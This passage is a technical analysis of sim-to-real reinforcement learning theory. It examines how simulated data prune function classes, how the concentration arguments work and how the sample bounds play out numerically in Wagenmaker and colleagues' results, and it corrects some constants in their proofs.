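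The percentage reduction falls further if the learner needs more precision. On a grid with steps of 0.001, a radius of 0.025 cuts 1,001 candidates to 317, which reduces the log-size by only 17%. The simulator narrows the range of plausible values to about a third of its original width, which lowers the log-size by about 1.15 no matter how fine the grid is.

In a linear class with d known features, a simulator with a small mismatch narrows the range of each weight. There are still d weights to learn, so the log-size of the class stays proportional to d.

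The saving can be larger when the features are unknown. Wagenmaker and colleagues motivate the restriction with this case, in which log|F| may be much greater than the dimension. Suppose the learner has a million candidate feature maps, each with four weights on the 101-value grid. The log-size is 13.8 for the maps plus 18.5 for the weights, or 32.3. If simulated data eliminate all but ten maps and leave 31 possible values for each weight, the log-size falls to 2.3 + 13.7 = 16.0, about half. But the simulator can only eliminate maps that fit its transitions badly. If two maps fit the simulator equally well but differ in how well they fit the real environment, the learner needs real data to choose between them.

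Completeness under T_sim also limits the benefit of pruning. It requires F to contain the functions T_sim fₕ₊₁, which a learner without a simulator could leave out. Pruning can never remove these functions, because their simulated Bellman residual is zero.

Trying many guesses also takes more real episodes. With ten steps, two actions, four features and ε = 0.1, the formula for ι gives about 13 guesses. The Õ in Theorem 3 hides this factor, which the main theorem does not have. If the constants in the two bounds are similar, the restriction must cut the logarithmic term to less than a thirteenth of its size to reduce the number of real episodes. Much of this increase looks avoidable. Every guess uses the same exploratory policies, so the learner could collect one real dataset and reuse it, and a union bound would add only a term of order log ι. The learner would still have to test each resulting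 policy separately, but each test takes only on the order of H² log(ι/δ)/ε² episodes.

The full class also still determines how much simulated data the learner needs. The settings in the algorithm imply at least

48dH · log²(8H|F|/δ) / g⁴

simulated episodes for a guess g. With d = H = 1 and δ = 0.05, the guess of 0.0625 in the push example requires about 300 million. Halving the guess multiplies this by 16, so the method depends on simulation being almost free.

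### Whether the saving is real

Theorem 3 improves an upper bound, which may overstate how much real data a learner would need without pruning. The union bound counts every candidate equally, but the candidates that a simulator eliminates are far from the function that best fits the simulator data, and real data usually eliminate them quickly too.

With 20 real pushes in the example, the observed success rate falls outside the range from 0.65 to 0.95 about one time in ten. The constraint then improves the estimate by moving it to the nearest surviving value. With 1,000 pushes, the observed rate is typically within 0.014 of the correct 0.75, and the constraint has no effect unless the rate is off by more than 0.10. Distinguishing 0.75 from 0.76 takes thousands of pushes, so the simulator hardly helps with that. The 26% saving here comes almost entirely from the way the proof counts candidates.

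Richer classes can really require a number of real records proportional to the log-size. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, prove this for contextual bandits, where the learner sees a random context before each choice. In their construction, one of K actions in each context succeeds with probability slightly above 1/2 and the rest with probability exactly 1/2. There is one candidate function for every way of assigning a best action to each context. With N candidates, any learner's regret over T rounds is, in the worst case, at least of order

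√( K T · ln N / ln K ).

The average loss therefore falls below ε only after about K ln N/(ε² ln K) rounds. The same paper shows that the difficulty depends on more than the size of the function class. For any set of policies, a different function class of the same size gives the same policies, but with it the learner's regret stays of order ln(N/δ) however many rounds are played.

The construction contains no simulator, but adding one suggests that the bound must in general depend on the log-size of the restricted set. Suppose every action in the simulator succeeds half the time, and the mismatch is as large as the advantage of the best action. The simulated data then fit all N candidates about equally well, so a safe radius keeps them all and the learner still needs as many real rounds as before. Pruning also seems unnecessary when the mismatch is much smaller than the advantage, because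 the learner can then identify the best action in every context from the simulator, and direct transfer works.

*Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for full decision processes. Without additional structure, data from an environment with different dynamics cannot, in the worst case, reduce the number of samples below what pure online learning requires.

A proof that the saving in Theorem 3 is real would need a family of problems with a large F, a small restricted set and an inaccurate best simulated policy. It would have to show that, on these problems, every learner that uses the simulator only for exploration needs real episodes in proportion to log|F|. Wagenmaker and colleagues' lower bounds do not show this, because they concern how hard it is to reach informative states, and the log-size of the class in their combination lock is only about H.

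### The constrained regression

The algorithm also needs a more powerful computational routine than Hy-Q or Wagenmaker and colleagues' main algorithm, which both need only ordinary least squares. Problem B.1 requires a routine that minimises the error on one dataset while keeping the error on another below a limit. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that ordinary regression can replace this routine for some classes, but not in general.

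Convex classes, which contain every weighted average of their members, are one such case. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2020) uses a regression of the same form to keep a bandit learner's estimates close to the best fit on randomly collected data. It shows that for any convex class, a weighted least squares routine can solve the constrained problem efficiently.

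In the simulator setting, the learner would minimise

Σ_real ( f(s, a) − label )² + w · Σ_sim ( f(s, a) − f̃ₕ(s, a) )²

and adjust the weight w until the constraint is just satisfied. Suppose f can take any value between 0 and 1 in the push example, and a small real sample has a success rate of 0.60. With γ = 0.025, the lowest permitted value is 0.642. The learner reaches it by giving the simulator's 0.80 a share of 21% in the average. If the real success rate is 0.75, the constraint already holds, so w is zero and the estimate stays at 0.75.

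Replacing the limit on squared distance from the simulator's fit with a penalty of w times that distance can fail when the class is not convex. Suppose only three functions are available, with real errors of 0, 0.7 and 1 and squared distances of 1, 0.4 and 0. If the limit is 0.5, the second function is the correct choice, because the first exceeds the limit and the third has a larger real error. But no value of w selects the second function, because the first has the lowest total when w is below 1 and the third when w is above 1. Neural networks with a fixed architecture generally form non-convex classes, so for them the penalty is a heuristic, even if each regression finds its exact minimum.

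## Concentration arguments that keep the right functions in the set

With finite data, sampling error affects the simulator's fit, the constraint built around it and the regression on real records. To prove Theorem 3, Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore need three facts to hold with high probability at every step h:

- The correct target, T_real f̂ₕ₊₁, satisfies the constraint, so the learner does not discard it.
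- Every function that satisfies the constraint has a small Bellman residual in the simulator, so it belongs to the restricted set.
- The error of the regression on real data depends on the size of the restricted set, not on the size of F.

The proofs rest on concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sample average can stray from its expected value.

### Averages over dependent records

The learner chooses each simulated policy after seeing the earlier episodes, so the simulated records are not independent. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independence, but the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers this case.

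Suppose two candidates for the puck's first push differ by 1 on hard pushes and agree on soft ones. Their mean squared difference on the data is then the share of hard pushes. Before each episode, the learner sets a probability of pushing hard, possibly in response to earlier results. Score 1 for a hard push and 0 for a soft one, and subtract the probability that the learner set. Given everything that happened earlier, the result averages zero, however the learner sets the probabilities. The inequality needs only this property and a limit on the size of each term. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of hard pushes in n episodes exceeds the average of the chosen probabilities by at most

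√( 2 log(1/δ) / n ),

which is 0.024 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. For functions with values between 0 and V_max, the limit is V_max² times as large.

This holds for two functions fixed in advance, but the learner picks the simulator's fit f̃ₕ after seeing the records. The proof therefore needs a uniform bound, one that holds for every pair of functions in Fₕ at once. A class of 101 functions has 10,201 ordered pairs, and a union bound over them raises the limit from 0.024 to 0.049.

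### Why regression errors shrink faster

For the regressions, Wagenmaker and colleagues use a lemma from the appendix of Song and colleagues. Suppose each label is the value of an unknown function f* plus noise that averages zero, and that f* belongs to Fₕ. If labels and functions lie between 0 and V_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ the least-squares fit to n records has a mean squared error of at most

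256 V_max² log(2|Fₕ|/δ) / n.

The mean is over the distributions that produced the records, which may again depend on earlier records.

This limit falls as 1/n, while the Azuma–Hoeffding limit falls only as 1/√n. The push example, in which a real push succeeds with probability 0.75, shows why. The excess loss of a candidate v on each push is its squared loss minus the squared loss of the correct value, 0.75. The average excess loss is (v − 0.75)², because the label noise cancels.

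| Candidate | Average excess loss | Standard deviation per push | Pushes until the average equals one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.087 | 75 |
| 0.76 | 0.0001 | 0.0087 | 7,500 |

The closer a candidate is to the correct value, the less its excess loss fluctuates, so the number of pushes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the error rather than its fourth power. If the learner instead estimated the squared loss of 0.76 on its own, the standard deviation would be about 0.23 per push. The learner would then need about 5 million pushes to reduce the standard error to 0.0001, the amount by which this loss exceeds that of 0.75.

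Song and colleagues turn this into a proof as follows:

1. For each f in Fₕ, consider its excess loss over f*. The expected value is the squared error of f, and the variance is at most 16V_max² times that error.
2. Apply Freedman's inequality, a relative of Azuma–Hoeffding that uses the variance of each term as well as its largest possible size, and take a union bound over Fₕ. For every f, the total excess loss then differs from its expected total by at most half that expected total plus 64V_max² log(2|Fₕ|/δ).
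3. Rearrange. The total expected squared error of every f is at most twice its total excess loss plus 128V_max² log(2|Fₕ|/δ).
4. The least-squares fit has a total excess loss of at most zero, because the regression could have chosen f*. Only the logarithmic term remains.

This argument gives a constant of 128. The published 256 comes from a version that lets f* lie slightly outside the class.

Because the constant is large, the regression lemma gives the better limit only once there are enough records. The limits below are for 101 functions, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05.

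| Records | Regression lemma | Azuma–Hoeffding, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.049 |
| 1 million | 0.0021 | 0.0049 |
| 100 million | 0.000021 | 0.00049 |

The proof of Theorem 3 uses the 1/n rate for both regressions and the slower 1/√n rate to relate the constraint, an average over simulated records, to expected values in the simulator. The slower rate therefore affects only the amount of simulated data needed. If the regression on real data had the slower rate and the rest of the proof stayed the same, the number of real episodes would grow as 1/ε¹⁶ instead of 1/ε⁸.

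### The correct target satisfies the constraint

GOLF must keep the optimal Q-function in its candidate set. This function is the same whatever data the learner collects, so Jin and colleagues can keep it there with a concentration inequality for dependent records. The set here must instead contain T_real f̂ₕ₊₁, which depends on the learner's own fit at the next step.

Wagenmaker and colleagues split the difference between this target and the simulator's fit f̃ₕ into two parts. The difference between T_real f̂ₕ₊₁ and T_sim f̂ₕ₊₁ is at most V_max·ε_sim at every state and action. The difference between T_sim f̂ₕ₊₁ and f̃ₕ is ordinary regression error, so the regression lemma limits its mean square. Since (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², the mean squared distance on n simulated records is at most

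2V_max²ε_sim² + (512V_max²/n) · log(4|Fₕ|/δ) + V_max² √( (2/n) · log(2|Fₕ|/δ) ).

The target satisfies the constraint if γ is at least this sum. The last term comes from Azuma–Hoeffding. The first term does not shrink with more data, and its factor of 2 comes from the inequality (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y². With unlimited simulated data, γ = V_max²ε_sim² would be enough.

The regression lemma assumes a single target, but f̂ₕ₊₁ could be any function in Fₕ₊₁ and may depend on the same simulated episodes. The union bound should therefore cover Fₕ₊₁ as well as Fₕ. The paper's lemma omits Fₕ₊₁, but this does not affect Theorem 3 because the algorithm's settings use log|F|. F combines the classes for all steps, so |F| is at least |Fₕ| · |Fₕ₊₁|.

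These settings also make the radius larger than the paper's condition requires. In the push example, guessing 0.0625 for the mismatch gives a radius of 0.039, but the mismatch term is 0.005, and with 300 million simulated pushes the two sampling terms add only about 0.0003. For a guess g, a radius of 3V_max²g² instead of 10V_max²g² would still satisfy the condition and would keep 21 values in the example instead of 39.

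### Survivors nearly fit the simulator

The constraint limits how far a surviving function can be from f̃ₕ on the simulated records, but the restricted set consists of functions that are close to T_sim f̂ₕ₊₁ on average in the simulator. Deriving the second condition from the first takes two steps.

The proof first uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to replace the average over records with an expected value, for all pairs of functions simultaneously. It then replaces f̃ₕ with T_sim f̂ₕ₊₁, which changes the mean squared distance by at most 2V_max times the root-mean-square difference between the two functions. By the regression lemma, that difference is at most about 16V_max √(log(2|Fₕ|/δ)/n). Taking the square root turns the regression's 1/n rate into a 1/√n rate.

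Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that the mean squared simulated residual of every survivor is at most

γ + 18V_max² √( log(4|Fₕ|/δ) / n ).

The derivation drops the factor of 2 from the second step, so the constant should be about 34. With that constant, the general condition on γ is slightly too weak to guarantee a limit of 2γ, but the algorithm collects enough simulated data for the guarantee to hold anyway. In the push example with 300 million simulated pushes, the corrected extra term is about 0.006, so the surviving functions have mean squared residuals of at most 0.045, below the 2γ limit of 0.078.

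### When real data affect the constraint

The regression on real data chooses the feasible function with the smallest squared error. Since the correct target is feasible, step 4 of the regression lemma's proof still works. However, the union bound in step 2 cannot cover only the feasible functions.

The feasible functions lie close to f̃ₕ, which depends on f̂ₕ₊₁. The learner fitted f̂ₕ₊₁ to real records from step h + 1, which come from the same episodes as the real records for step h. The learner therefore chooses among the feasible functions using data from the same episodes that helped determine which functions are feasible.

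A small set doesn't justify a small allowance for chance if we used the data to choose the set. If we toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each and keep only the coin with the most heads, the remaining set has one member, but the probability that this coin shows ten heads is about 0.62. For a coin picked beforehand, the probability is about 0.001.

Wagenmaker and colleagues avoid this problem with a larger set that does not depend on the real data. At step h, it contains every function whose mean squared simulated residual is at most 2γ for some next-step function in Fₕ₊₁. Because the definition uses expected values in the simulator, and the learner chooses the simulated policies without using real data, the set is fixed before the learner collects the real episodes for a given guess. It contains every feasible function whatever f̂ₕ₊₁ turns out to be, so a union bound over it is valid for any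 one target.

But the target also depends on the real data through f̂ₕ₊₁, so the union bound must cover every pair of a function at step h and a possible next-step function. The paper's Lemma B.2 counts only the functions at step h. Song and colleagues make the same omission in their analysis of Hy-Q, where they fix the next-step function and take a union bound only over steps and iterations. Their result still holds because it contains the log-size of the whole of F, which is large enough to cover both functions.

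The paper's next step, which replaces the number of functions at step h with |F̃|, the number of complete candidates that nearly fit the simulator at every step, has a related problem. The paper assumes that |F̃| is at least as large as the number it replaces, but it can be smaller. In the puck example, let F₂ contain the correct step-2 function and the over-optimistic one that values every push at 1. Let F₁ contain the functions with values (0.8, 0.7), (0.65, 0.7) and (1.0, 1.1) for hard and soft pushes, and set γ to 0.02. Each of the three functions in F₁ is close to the simulated backup of some function in F₂, so the count in Lemma B.2 is three. But the over-optimistic step-2 function does not fit the known rewards, so only two complete candidates survive.

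Both problems disappear if the union bound covers only the pairs that the algorithm can produce. Any feasible function at step h, paired with f̂ₕ₊₁, can be extended to a complete candidate. The functions for later steps are the learner's own fits, which have small simulated residuals. The functions for earlier steps come from applying T_sim repeatedly. Completeness guarantees that F contains them, and their simulated residuals are zero. Every possible pair is therefore part of a complete candidate in F̃, so there are at most |F̃| pairs, and two in the puck example. The bound in Theorem 3 is correct as stated, with log|F̃| and no additional term for the next-step function.

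The learner could also avoid the dependence by using separate real episodes for each step. The next-step fit, the target and the feasible set at step h would then be fixed before the regression used its records, so a union bound over the feasible functions alone would be valid. But each regression would get only 1/H of the episodes, so splitting them helps only if it shrinks the logarithmic term by more than a factor of H.

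### From the simulated data to every policy

So far we have measured residuals on the distribution of the simulated data. Suppose only 1% of simulated first pushes are hard. A candidate that is wrong by 0.5 about hard pushes and right about soft ones then has a mean squared residual of 0.0025, but under a policy that always pushes hard, the same candidate's average residual is 0.5.

The restricted set in Theorem 3 instead limits a candidate's average residual along the path of every policy. The set therefore also doesn't depend on which policies the simulation used, so the theorem can state the required number of real episodes in advance. Getting from one set to the other requires simulated data that covers everything simulated policies can reach.

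Wagenmaker and colleagues collect these data with CoverTraj, a procedure from *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022). That paper studies learners that explore before they know the reward and must later find a good policy for any reward. CoverTraj relies on the simulator's known d-dimensional features. It groups the possible feature vectors by how easily a policy can reach them, and measures how much uncertainty about each vector remains given the data. As in Hy-Q's proof, this uncertainty is the vector's length, measured with the inverse of a matrix summed over the vectors already seen.

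Let b be the accuracy setting of the procedure, which the paper writes as β. For group i,

- no policy reaches the group with probability above 2^(1−i), and
- the uncertainty of every vector in the group is at most 2^i · b.

Multiplying the limit on a group's uncertainty by the limit on the probability of reaching it gives 2b for every group. A direction that no policy can reach more than one time in eight may be eight times as uncertain as one that a policy can always reach. The number of groups, m, is about log₂(1/b). For any policy, the probability of reaching a vector outside all the groups is at most b. The average uncertainty along any policy's path is therefore at most (2m + 1)b.

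In the simulator, next-state probabilities are linear in the features. For any policy, the expected residual at step h is consequently a linear function of the features at step h − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average residual is at most the product of two quantities:

- its average uncertainty at step h − 1, which is at most (2m + 1)b, and
- the square root of the total squared residual that it would produce at step h if it took over after each simulated record for step h − 1.

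Because the simulated data contain random actions at step h, switching to another policy's actions increases the total squared residual by at most a factor of A, the number of actions. If candidates have mean squared residuals of at most 2γ, the second quantity is at most about √(2Anγ). CoverTraj uses on the order of dH/b² episodes, so b cancels in the product. The squared average residual of every policy is then at most of order AdHγ, up to logarithmic factors.

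The paper applies Azuma–Hoeffding to one fixed candidate but states the result for all of F. A union bound over F extends the result to every candidate and adds log|F| to a sampling term. The algorithm sets b small enough to keep that term below the main one, so the order of the final bound doesn't change.

The same argument explains why the algorithm's smallest guesses lead to policies that are nearly optimal in the simulator.

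### The cost in simulated episodes

CoverTraj normally has to learn how to reach each group of features. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' setting, the learner can already compute the best simulated policy for any reward, so the number of episodes follows directly from b and lies between 12dH/b² and (48dH/b²) · log(48d/b²).

Let L = log(8H|F|/δ). For a guess g, the algorithm sets γ = 10V_max²g² and b = γ/(20V_max²L) = g²/(2L). Substituting this b into the lower limit gives the earlier minimum of 48dHL²/g⁴ simulated episodes. When g is close to ε_sim, the number of episodes is of order dH(log|F|)²/ε_sim⁴. It depends on the size of the full class F because the uniform bounds must hold before the learner has discarded any functions, so pruning moves this dependence to the simulated data.

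For the push example, CoverTraj's exact schedule requires about 11.5 billion episodes at g = 0.0625, well above the minimum of 300 million. Yet 10,000 simulated pushes would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about 0.01, so the number of episodes is this high mostly because of the analysis.

Part of the excess comes from the choice of b. The condition on γ would still hold if √L replaced L in the formula for b, and this would remove one factor of L from the lower limit. In the push example, the limit would fall from 300 million to about 30 million.

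The factor 1/g⁴ comes from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which gives an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The constraint concerns squared distances of order g², so n must be of order 1/g⁴ for the error to fall below g². But when two functions are close, their squared difference has a small variance. Using Freedman's inequality, as in the regression lemma, could exploit this. The required n would then grow as 1/g², although the restricted set would be larger by a constant factor.

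The difference would be large because the algorithm tries many small guesses. In the earlier example with ten steps and four features, the 13th and last guess is 2⁻¹³. Even if F contained only one function, this guess would require more than 10²⁰ simulated episodes, which would take about 15,000 years at a billion episodes per second. With a 1/g² rate and one factor of L, it would require about 10¹² episodes, before accounting for the change in constants. Fast simulation is therefore not enough to make the published settings practical, even when real episodes are scarce.

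### Infinite classes

If F is infinite, the union bounds use a finite cover, chosen so that every function in F is within η of some member at every state and action. Replacing a function with its nearest member changes each squared distance in the constraint by at most about 4V_max·η. With V_max = 1, η = 0.0001 and a radius of 0.005, increasing the radius by 8% is enough to allow for this change. The labels also change by at most η, because the maximum over actions can't change by more than the largest change in the individual values. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the approximation changes the regression's rate only by an additional logarithm of n.

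When the features are also unknown, the cover must include the possible feature maps. If Φ is a finite set of candidate maps, Song and colleagues put the log-size of the cover at order H·d·log(B|Φ|/ε), where B is the maximum length of a weight vector. The factor of d on log|Φ| is unnecessary because a learner picks only one map per step, along with d weights for it. This gives a log-size of order H·log|Φ| + H·d·log(B/ε).

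Wagenmaker and colleagues don't include covers in Theorem 3. They note that the natural class for their combination lock, all tables of values, is infinite, so they allow only a finite list of values to avoid a covering argument.

### When completeness fails

Completeness has a different role in each regression. If F lacks the simulated backup T_sim f̂ₕ₊₁, the constraint is centred on the wrong function. If F lacks the real backup T_real f̂ₕ₊₁, which is the correct target, the learner can only look for a good substitute.

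Suppose that, on the simulated data, F can approximate each backup only to within a root-mean-square error of a. With unlimited simulated data, f̃ₕ then lies within a of the simulated backup, the best substitute lies within a of the real backup, and the two backups differ by at most V_max·ε_sim. To be sure of keeping the substitute, the learner needs a radius of

(V_max·ε_sim + 2a)².

With V_max = 1 and both ε_sim and a equal to 0.05, the radius is 0.0225 instead of 0.0025. In the push example, the larger radius keeps 31 values instead of 11. The learner does not need to know a, because the algorithm tries a series of radii and the larger ones allow for both kinds of error.

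A larger radius can make up for a missing simulated backup, because the regression on real data can still find the correct target, but not for a missing real backup. Song and colleagues' lemma shows this for unconstrained regression. If the best function in the class has a mean squared error of η on the data, the error bound for the fitted function increases by 3η, regardless of the amount of data. The fitted function then supplies the labels for the step before, so the errors can accumulate over an episode.

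Methods such as GOLF can test candidates from F against regressions in a second class. ℓ-GOLF, the version for general loss functions in *Eluder dimension*, takes both classes as inputs. The second class can contain backups that F lacks, without adding candidates to F. Fitted Q-iteration can't separate candidates from regression functions, because each function it fits becomes part of the final candidate and also determines the next regression's target.

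## Exploring the real environment after the restriction

In the puck example, a radius of 0.02 leaves two candidates, which assign a hard first push values of 0.8 and 0.65. A learner can distinguish them only by pushing hard in the real environment. If it follows the simulator's best policy, it always pushes softly, so it would still have both candidates after a million real episodes.

In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) prove that if the real system has changed since engineers fitted the simulator, and the change affects only states and actions that the learner never reaches, the learner's data cannot reveal it. Their example is a shop that keeps placing the same order and sells out. Its records show that all the stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. If the outcomes of an untried action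 keep drifting, the loss from never trying it can grow with the square of time.

Wagenmaker and colleagues express the requirement as a coverage factor C. For every policy π, step h and set Z of state–action pairs, the real environment must satisfy

P(π visits Z at step h) ≤ C · P(the exploring learner visits Z at step h) + a small error.

The number of real episodes in the bound then grows as C² · log(4H|F̃|/δ), where F̃ is the restricted set. In a combination lock with 20 steps, a policy that holds out always reaches the junction, while random play reaches it once in 262,144 episodes. For random play, C is therefore about 262,144 and C² is about 7 × 10¹⁰. Even if pruning left only two candidates, the logarithmic term would be about 8 (with δ = 0.05), so the learner mainly needs a better way to explore.

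### Transferring policies that explore

Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that exploring usually takes less precision than solving the task. Getting a puck into a goal may require an exact motion, but any policy that hits the puck produces data on how it slides. They therefore train exploratory policies in the simulator and run them in the real environment, a method they call exploration policy transfer.

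The method needs a measure of how well a policy explores. In the simulator, a known feature vector φ(s, a) with d entries and length at most 1 describes each state–action pair. Averaging φφᵀ over the pairs that a policy visits at step h gives a matrix whose smallest eigenvalue measures how well the policy covers the direction it covers worst. λ* is the highest value of this eigenvalue that any policy can achieve, taken at the step where that highest value is lowest. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so λ* is at most 1/d. For the puck's first push, the features can mark which push the arm makes. Pushing hard half the time then gives a smallest eigenvalue of 1/2, the best possible for d = 2.

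With a budget of T real episodes, the method has four stages:

1. For each step h, find a set of policies that together cover the simulator's features at step h.
2. In each of T/2 real episodes, pick a step h at random and a policy from its set. Follow the policy up to and including step h, then act uniformly at random.
3. Run fitted Q-iteration on the real records.
4. Run the resulting policy and the simulator's best policy for T/4 real episodes each, and return the one with the higher average reward.

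The search in stage 1 does not require λ* as an input. With high probability, it finds policies whose averaged matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ*/(8d). The version that prunes with simulated data uses the same exploratory policies but replaces the regression in stage 3 with the constrained regression.

### The guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that the real environment and the simulator are both low-rank Markov decision processes, that F is complete under both Bellman operators, and that

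ε_sim ≤ λ* / (64dHA³),

where A is the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then finds a policy within ε of the best if the number of real episodes is at least a constant times

(d²H¹⁶/ε⁸) · log(H|F|/δ).

The condition on ε_sim does not depend on ε. A simulator that meets it can therefore help the learner reach any target error ε, even one far smaller than ε_sim. The number of episodes grows only polynomially with the horizon.

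### Why a short stretch of random actions is enough

Random actions normally take exponentially long to find a particular sequence, but Lemma B.4 shows that the sequence is short here because the exploratory policies bring the learner close to any state that matters.

Call a real state–action pair poorly covered if its feature vector is still very uncertain given the exploring learner's data, in the sense used in Hy-Q's proof. The argument then runs as follows:

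1. In reality, the exploring learner rarely visits poorly covered pairs. If it visited them often, its data would leave little uncertainty about them.
2. Visit probabilities in the two environments differ by at most Hε_sim, so the same policies rarely visit these pairs in the simulator either.
3. In the simulator, the policies cover every feature direction at the step before. If any state and action led to poorly covered pairs with high probability, the policies would visit those pairs often. So no simulated action leads there with high probability, and no real one does, because the transitions differ by at most ε_sim.

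Whatever a policy does in reality, the probability that its next state is poorly covered is therefore at most

ξ = 2√(16dHAε_sim/λ*).

The probability of remaining among such states for k steps in a row is at most ξᵏ. To bring this below a small number κ, k must be about

k* = log(1/κ) / log(1/ξ).

Almost every real path therefore passes through a well-covered pair within its last k* steps. From there, random actions copy the rest of the path with probability at least 1/A^k*.

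The theorem's condition on ε_sim makes ξ at most 1/A. With κ set to ε/(64H²), A^k* is then at most about 64AH²/ε, which is polynomial in H. (The published lemma has k* − 2 in the exponent, but the steps of its proof give k*. The correction multiplies the theorem's bound by at most A².)

The same calculation explains the high powers in Theorem 1. The coverage factor C is of order dH²A^k*/(ε·ε_sim), and the regression needs about C²H⁴/ε² episodes, which comes to

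d²H¹²/(ε⁶ε_sim²).

Oddly, this expression grows as the simulator improves. But once ε_sim falls below ε/(4H²), direct transfer is accurate enough, which is why the learner also tests the simulator's best policy in stage 4. Substituting ε/(4H²) for ε_sim gives the theorem's d²H¹⁶/ε⁸.

The bound could have a lower power of 1/ε. Since ε_sim is only an upper limit on the mismatch, the proof can set ε_sim to the largest value the condition allows, even if the actual mismatch is smaller. The number of episodes then grows as 1/ε⁶, with an additional factor of order d²A⁶/(H²λ*²).

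### Why the actions must be random

Proposition 5 uses the earlier two-step example, in which a policy that plays only a₁ and a₄ covers the simulator's features but misses the best real action, which is a₂ or a₃.

The failure occurs because the learner doesn't know which real feature vectors belong to a₂ and a₃, so it can't infer their outcomes from data on the other two actions and has to try them. With uniformly random first actions, it tries each in a quarter of episodes and needs on the order of 1/ε_sim² episodes to find the better one. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead explain the failure by saying that a policy that covers the simulator's features may not cover the real ones, but in this example the policy covers both real feature directions too.

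The published algorithm would not do this. Its random actions begin after step h, and h is at least 1, so an exploratory policy always chooses the action at step 1, which is the only action that matters in the example. A simple fix is to add some episodes that are random from the start, which the proof also requires.

### Solving the combination lock

Proposition 4 applies Theorem 1 to the lock. There d = 4, because the features mark the four state–action pairs, and λ* = 1/4. The condition becomes ε_sim ≤ 1/(8192H), and the bound is of order (H¹⁷/ε⁸) · log(H/δ), where the extra H comes from log|F|. (Strictly, λ* is zero, because every episode starts in s₁ and no policy can visit s₂ at step 1. The value of 1/4 holds from step 2 onwards, and random first actions cover step 1.)

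To cover all four pairs at step H − 1, some exploratory policies must reach the junction, and they reach it as often in the real environment as in the simulator. The table shows the consequences for 20 steps, with ε_sim at its limit of 1/163,840. Telling the two versions of the lock apart takes on the order of 1/ε_sim² visits to the junction, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁰.

| How the learner explores | Share of episodes that reach the junction | Episodes needed, in order of magnitude |
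|---|---|---|
| Random actions throughout | 1 in 262,144 | 10¹⁶ |
| Exploratory policies with the minimum coverage guaranteed | about 1 in 320 | 10¹³ |
| Exploratory policies with even coverage | about 1 in 10 | 10¹¹ |

The share falls in proportion to 1/H for exploratory policies, but halves with every extra step for random play.

Theorem 1's bound is far more pessimistic. The exponential lower bound for direct transfer applies to errors below ε_sim/32, and at that accuracy Theorem 1's bound is about 10⁷⁷ episodes before constants.

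### Reading the bound with numbers

A smaller example, with two features, ten steps and two actions, gives the theorem its best chance. Even with the highest possible λ*, 1/2, the condition requires

ε_sim ≤ 0.5 / (64 × 2 × 10 × 8) ≈ 0.00005.

With a simulator this accurate, the simulation lemma guarantees that direct transfer loses at most about 0.01 out of a maximum return of 10, or 0.0044 under the tighter version of the bound.

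Suppose the learner wants ε = 0.005. The theorem's bound is

2² × 10¹⁶ / 0.005⁸ ≈ 10³⁵

episodes, before the logarithm and the constant, which the proof would put at roughly 10¹⁴. The exponential term that the theorem avoids, 2ᴴ, is only 1,024. And by the tighter bound, direct transfer already meets this target without any exploration. For ε = 0.001, which direct transfer might miss, the theorem asks for about 4 × 10⁴⁰.

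The 1,024 figure is a coverage factor, not a number of episodes, so a fairer comparison applies the same regression analysis to both methods. Random play produces any given sequence of ten actions with probability 1/1,024, so C is at most 1,024 without a simulator. The formula C²H⁴/ε² then gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes, again ignoring constants. On this problem, the proof therefore gives a much better guarantee for purely random play than for exploratory policies.

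This is because the random stretch, k* = log₂(64 × 100/0.005), rounds up to 21 steps, while an episode has only ten. The lemma allows for more random actions than an episode contains, so the exploratory policies don't improve its guarantee. For the same ε, k* is shorter than the episode only when episodes have at least about 24 steps, and the theorem's bound is lower than the bound for random play only when they have at least about 60.

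The simulator work is also implausibly large. In this example, the guarantee for stage 1 allows on the order of 10¹⁶ policy optimisations, each of which finds the best simulated policy for some reward.

Theorem 1 therefore distinguishes polynomial from exponential growth, and its proof shows why exploratory policies can tolerate a simulator's errors, but an engineer cannot use the theorem to predict how many real episodes a robot will need. The restricted set in Theorem 3 does not change this, because it affects only the logarithmic factor.

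### What the exponential gain is measured against

Wagenmaker and colleagues' exponential lower bounds apply only to naive exploration without a simulator and to direct transfer with random actions. Both methods are common because they are easy to run.

An online learner can do better than either. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several algorithms that learn low-rank problems in polynomially many episodes without a simulator, but most need computations that are often unavailable in practice. GOLF, which acts on the most optimistic surviving candidate, would also solve the lock in polynomially many episodes. It keeps exploring because candidates that value the junction highly remain in its version space until it has collected evidence against them. For the 20-step lock and an error of ε_sim/32, GOLF's guarantee is on the order of 10¹⁸ episodes, ignoring constants, compared with 10⁷⁷ for Theorem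 1.

The simulator's proven advantage is therefore computational, like the advantage of good offline data in Hy-Q. With exploratory policies from a simulator, ordinary regression and random actions are enough, whereas nobody knows how to run GOLF efficiently in general. Theorem 1 does not show that a learner with a simulator needs fewer real episodes than the best online learner.

### Weakening the condition

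The condition on ε_sim is stricter than a polynomial bound requires. A more general theorem in the appendix to Wagenmaker and colleagues' paper gives a polynomial bound if ξ is between 1/A and 1, because the random stretch remains logarithmic in 1/ε. This allows a mismatch almost A² times as large, but the power of 1/ε rises without limit as ξ approaches 1. With four actions, for example, a mismatch four times the original limit raises ξ from 1/4 to 1/2, so A^k* grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the example with two actions, the theorem no longer applies once the mismatch reaches about 0.0002.

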